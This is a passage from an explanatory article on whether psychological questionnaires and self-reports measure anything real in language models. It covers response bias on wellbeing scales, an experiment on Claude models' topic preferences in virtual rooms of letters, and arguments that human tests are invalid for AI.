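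Scores near the midpoint are also hard to interpret. With the original prompt, three of the four models averaged within 10 points of the midpoint of 168. These models may have moderate wellbeing, may not distinguish the two kinds of item, or may have been trained to be noncommittal about their inner states. The researchers point out that if a developer rewards a model for denying feelings, its denials aren't evidence that it has none, and that claims to have feelings aren't evidence either if the model learned to make them. Response bias is therefore only one of several reasons not to read a Ryff total as a measure of a model's wellbeing.

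Self-report did better in another experiment by Tagliabue and Dung. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let each one explore four virtual rooms of letters. One room had letters on the model's own favorite subjects, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. If the subject made no difference, about 25% of the letters a model read would have come from its favorite room. The share was 55% for Sonnet 4, 42% for Opus 4 and 26% for Sonnet 3.7.

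Opus 4 still read its favorite letters most often when that room cost ten times as much to enter as the room of criticism. Sonnet 4 mostly switched to the room of criticism when that room paid the highest reward. So an open-ended statement about preferences predicted behavior in two of three models, at least without rewards. The evidence would be stronger if some rooms had contained another model's favorite subjects, because a general preference for open-ended conversation over chores and insults would produce the same choices.

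### What follows for scores, instruments and self-report in general

Response bias can make uncorrected scores misleading, especially on instruments with no reverse-coded items, even when alpha is high. This can happen even if models have traits and are no more biased than people, as long as the models differ more in bias than in the trait. That condition is well established for the open-weight models. The problem is smaller for balanced scales and hardly affects comparisons between personas played by the same model.

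A stronger claim than response bias is that human tests are invalid for language models. Sühr and colleagues argue this most directly in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. They argue that a psychological test rests on a theory about people and is calibrated on a human population, so using it on anything else without new validation misinterprets the scores. On this view, it would be unjustified to call even an unbiased model with a perfectly consistent profile "extraverted", because nobody has shown that the items relate to its behavior as they do to people's.

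That puts the burden of proof in the right place. The failures on sexism, racism and everyday advice suggest that the doubts are also justified in practice, although several of the behavioral measures are weak. But a test can be valid for one use and not another. For example, a Big Five questionnaire may be a reasonable check on whether a model can portray an anxious character, yet provide no evidence about the model's own anxiety.

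Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests for AI systems. Contreras's results show that new items are not enough, because on four of the five scales even highly reliable scores were nearly unrelated to what people saw in the models' behavior. A test built for AI also needs evidence linking its scores to behavior, which the human tests lack for language models.

Response bias affects answers to a particular kind of question, so it does not show that all self-report is uninformative. A model that can't rate itself from 1 to 5 may still be able to describe its preferences in words, and the choices of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 are modest evidence that some models can. The Pinocchio Inventory showed that even rating scales retain some structure after correction, though stable differences in what models claim about themselves need not match any other differences between them.

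To show that self-report is unsuitable for language models in general, researchers would have to show that self-ratings, forced choices and open-ended descriptions all fail to predict behavior that can be measured well. In the best tests of this, the human ratings had reliabilities between .31 and .62, which is too low to determine whether self-reports predict most of the behaviors involved.
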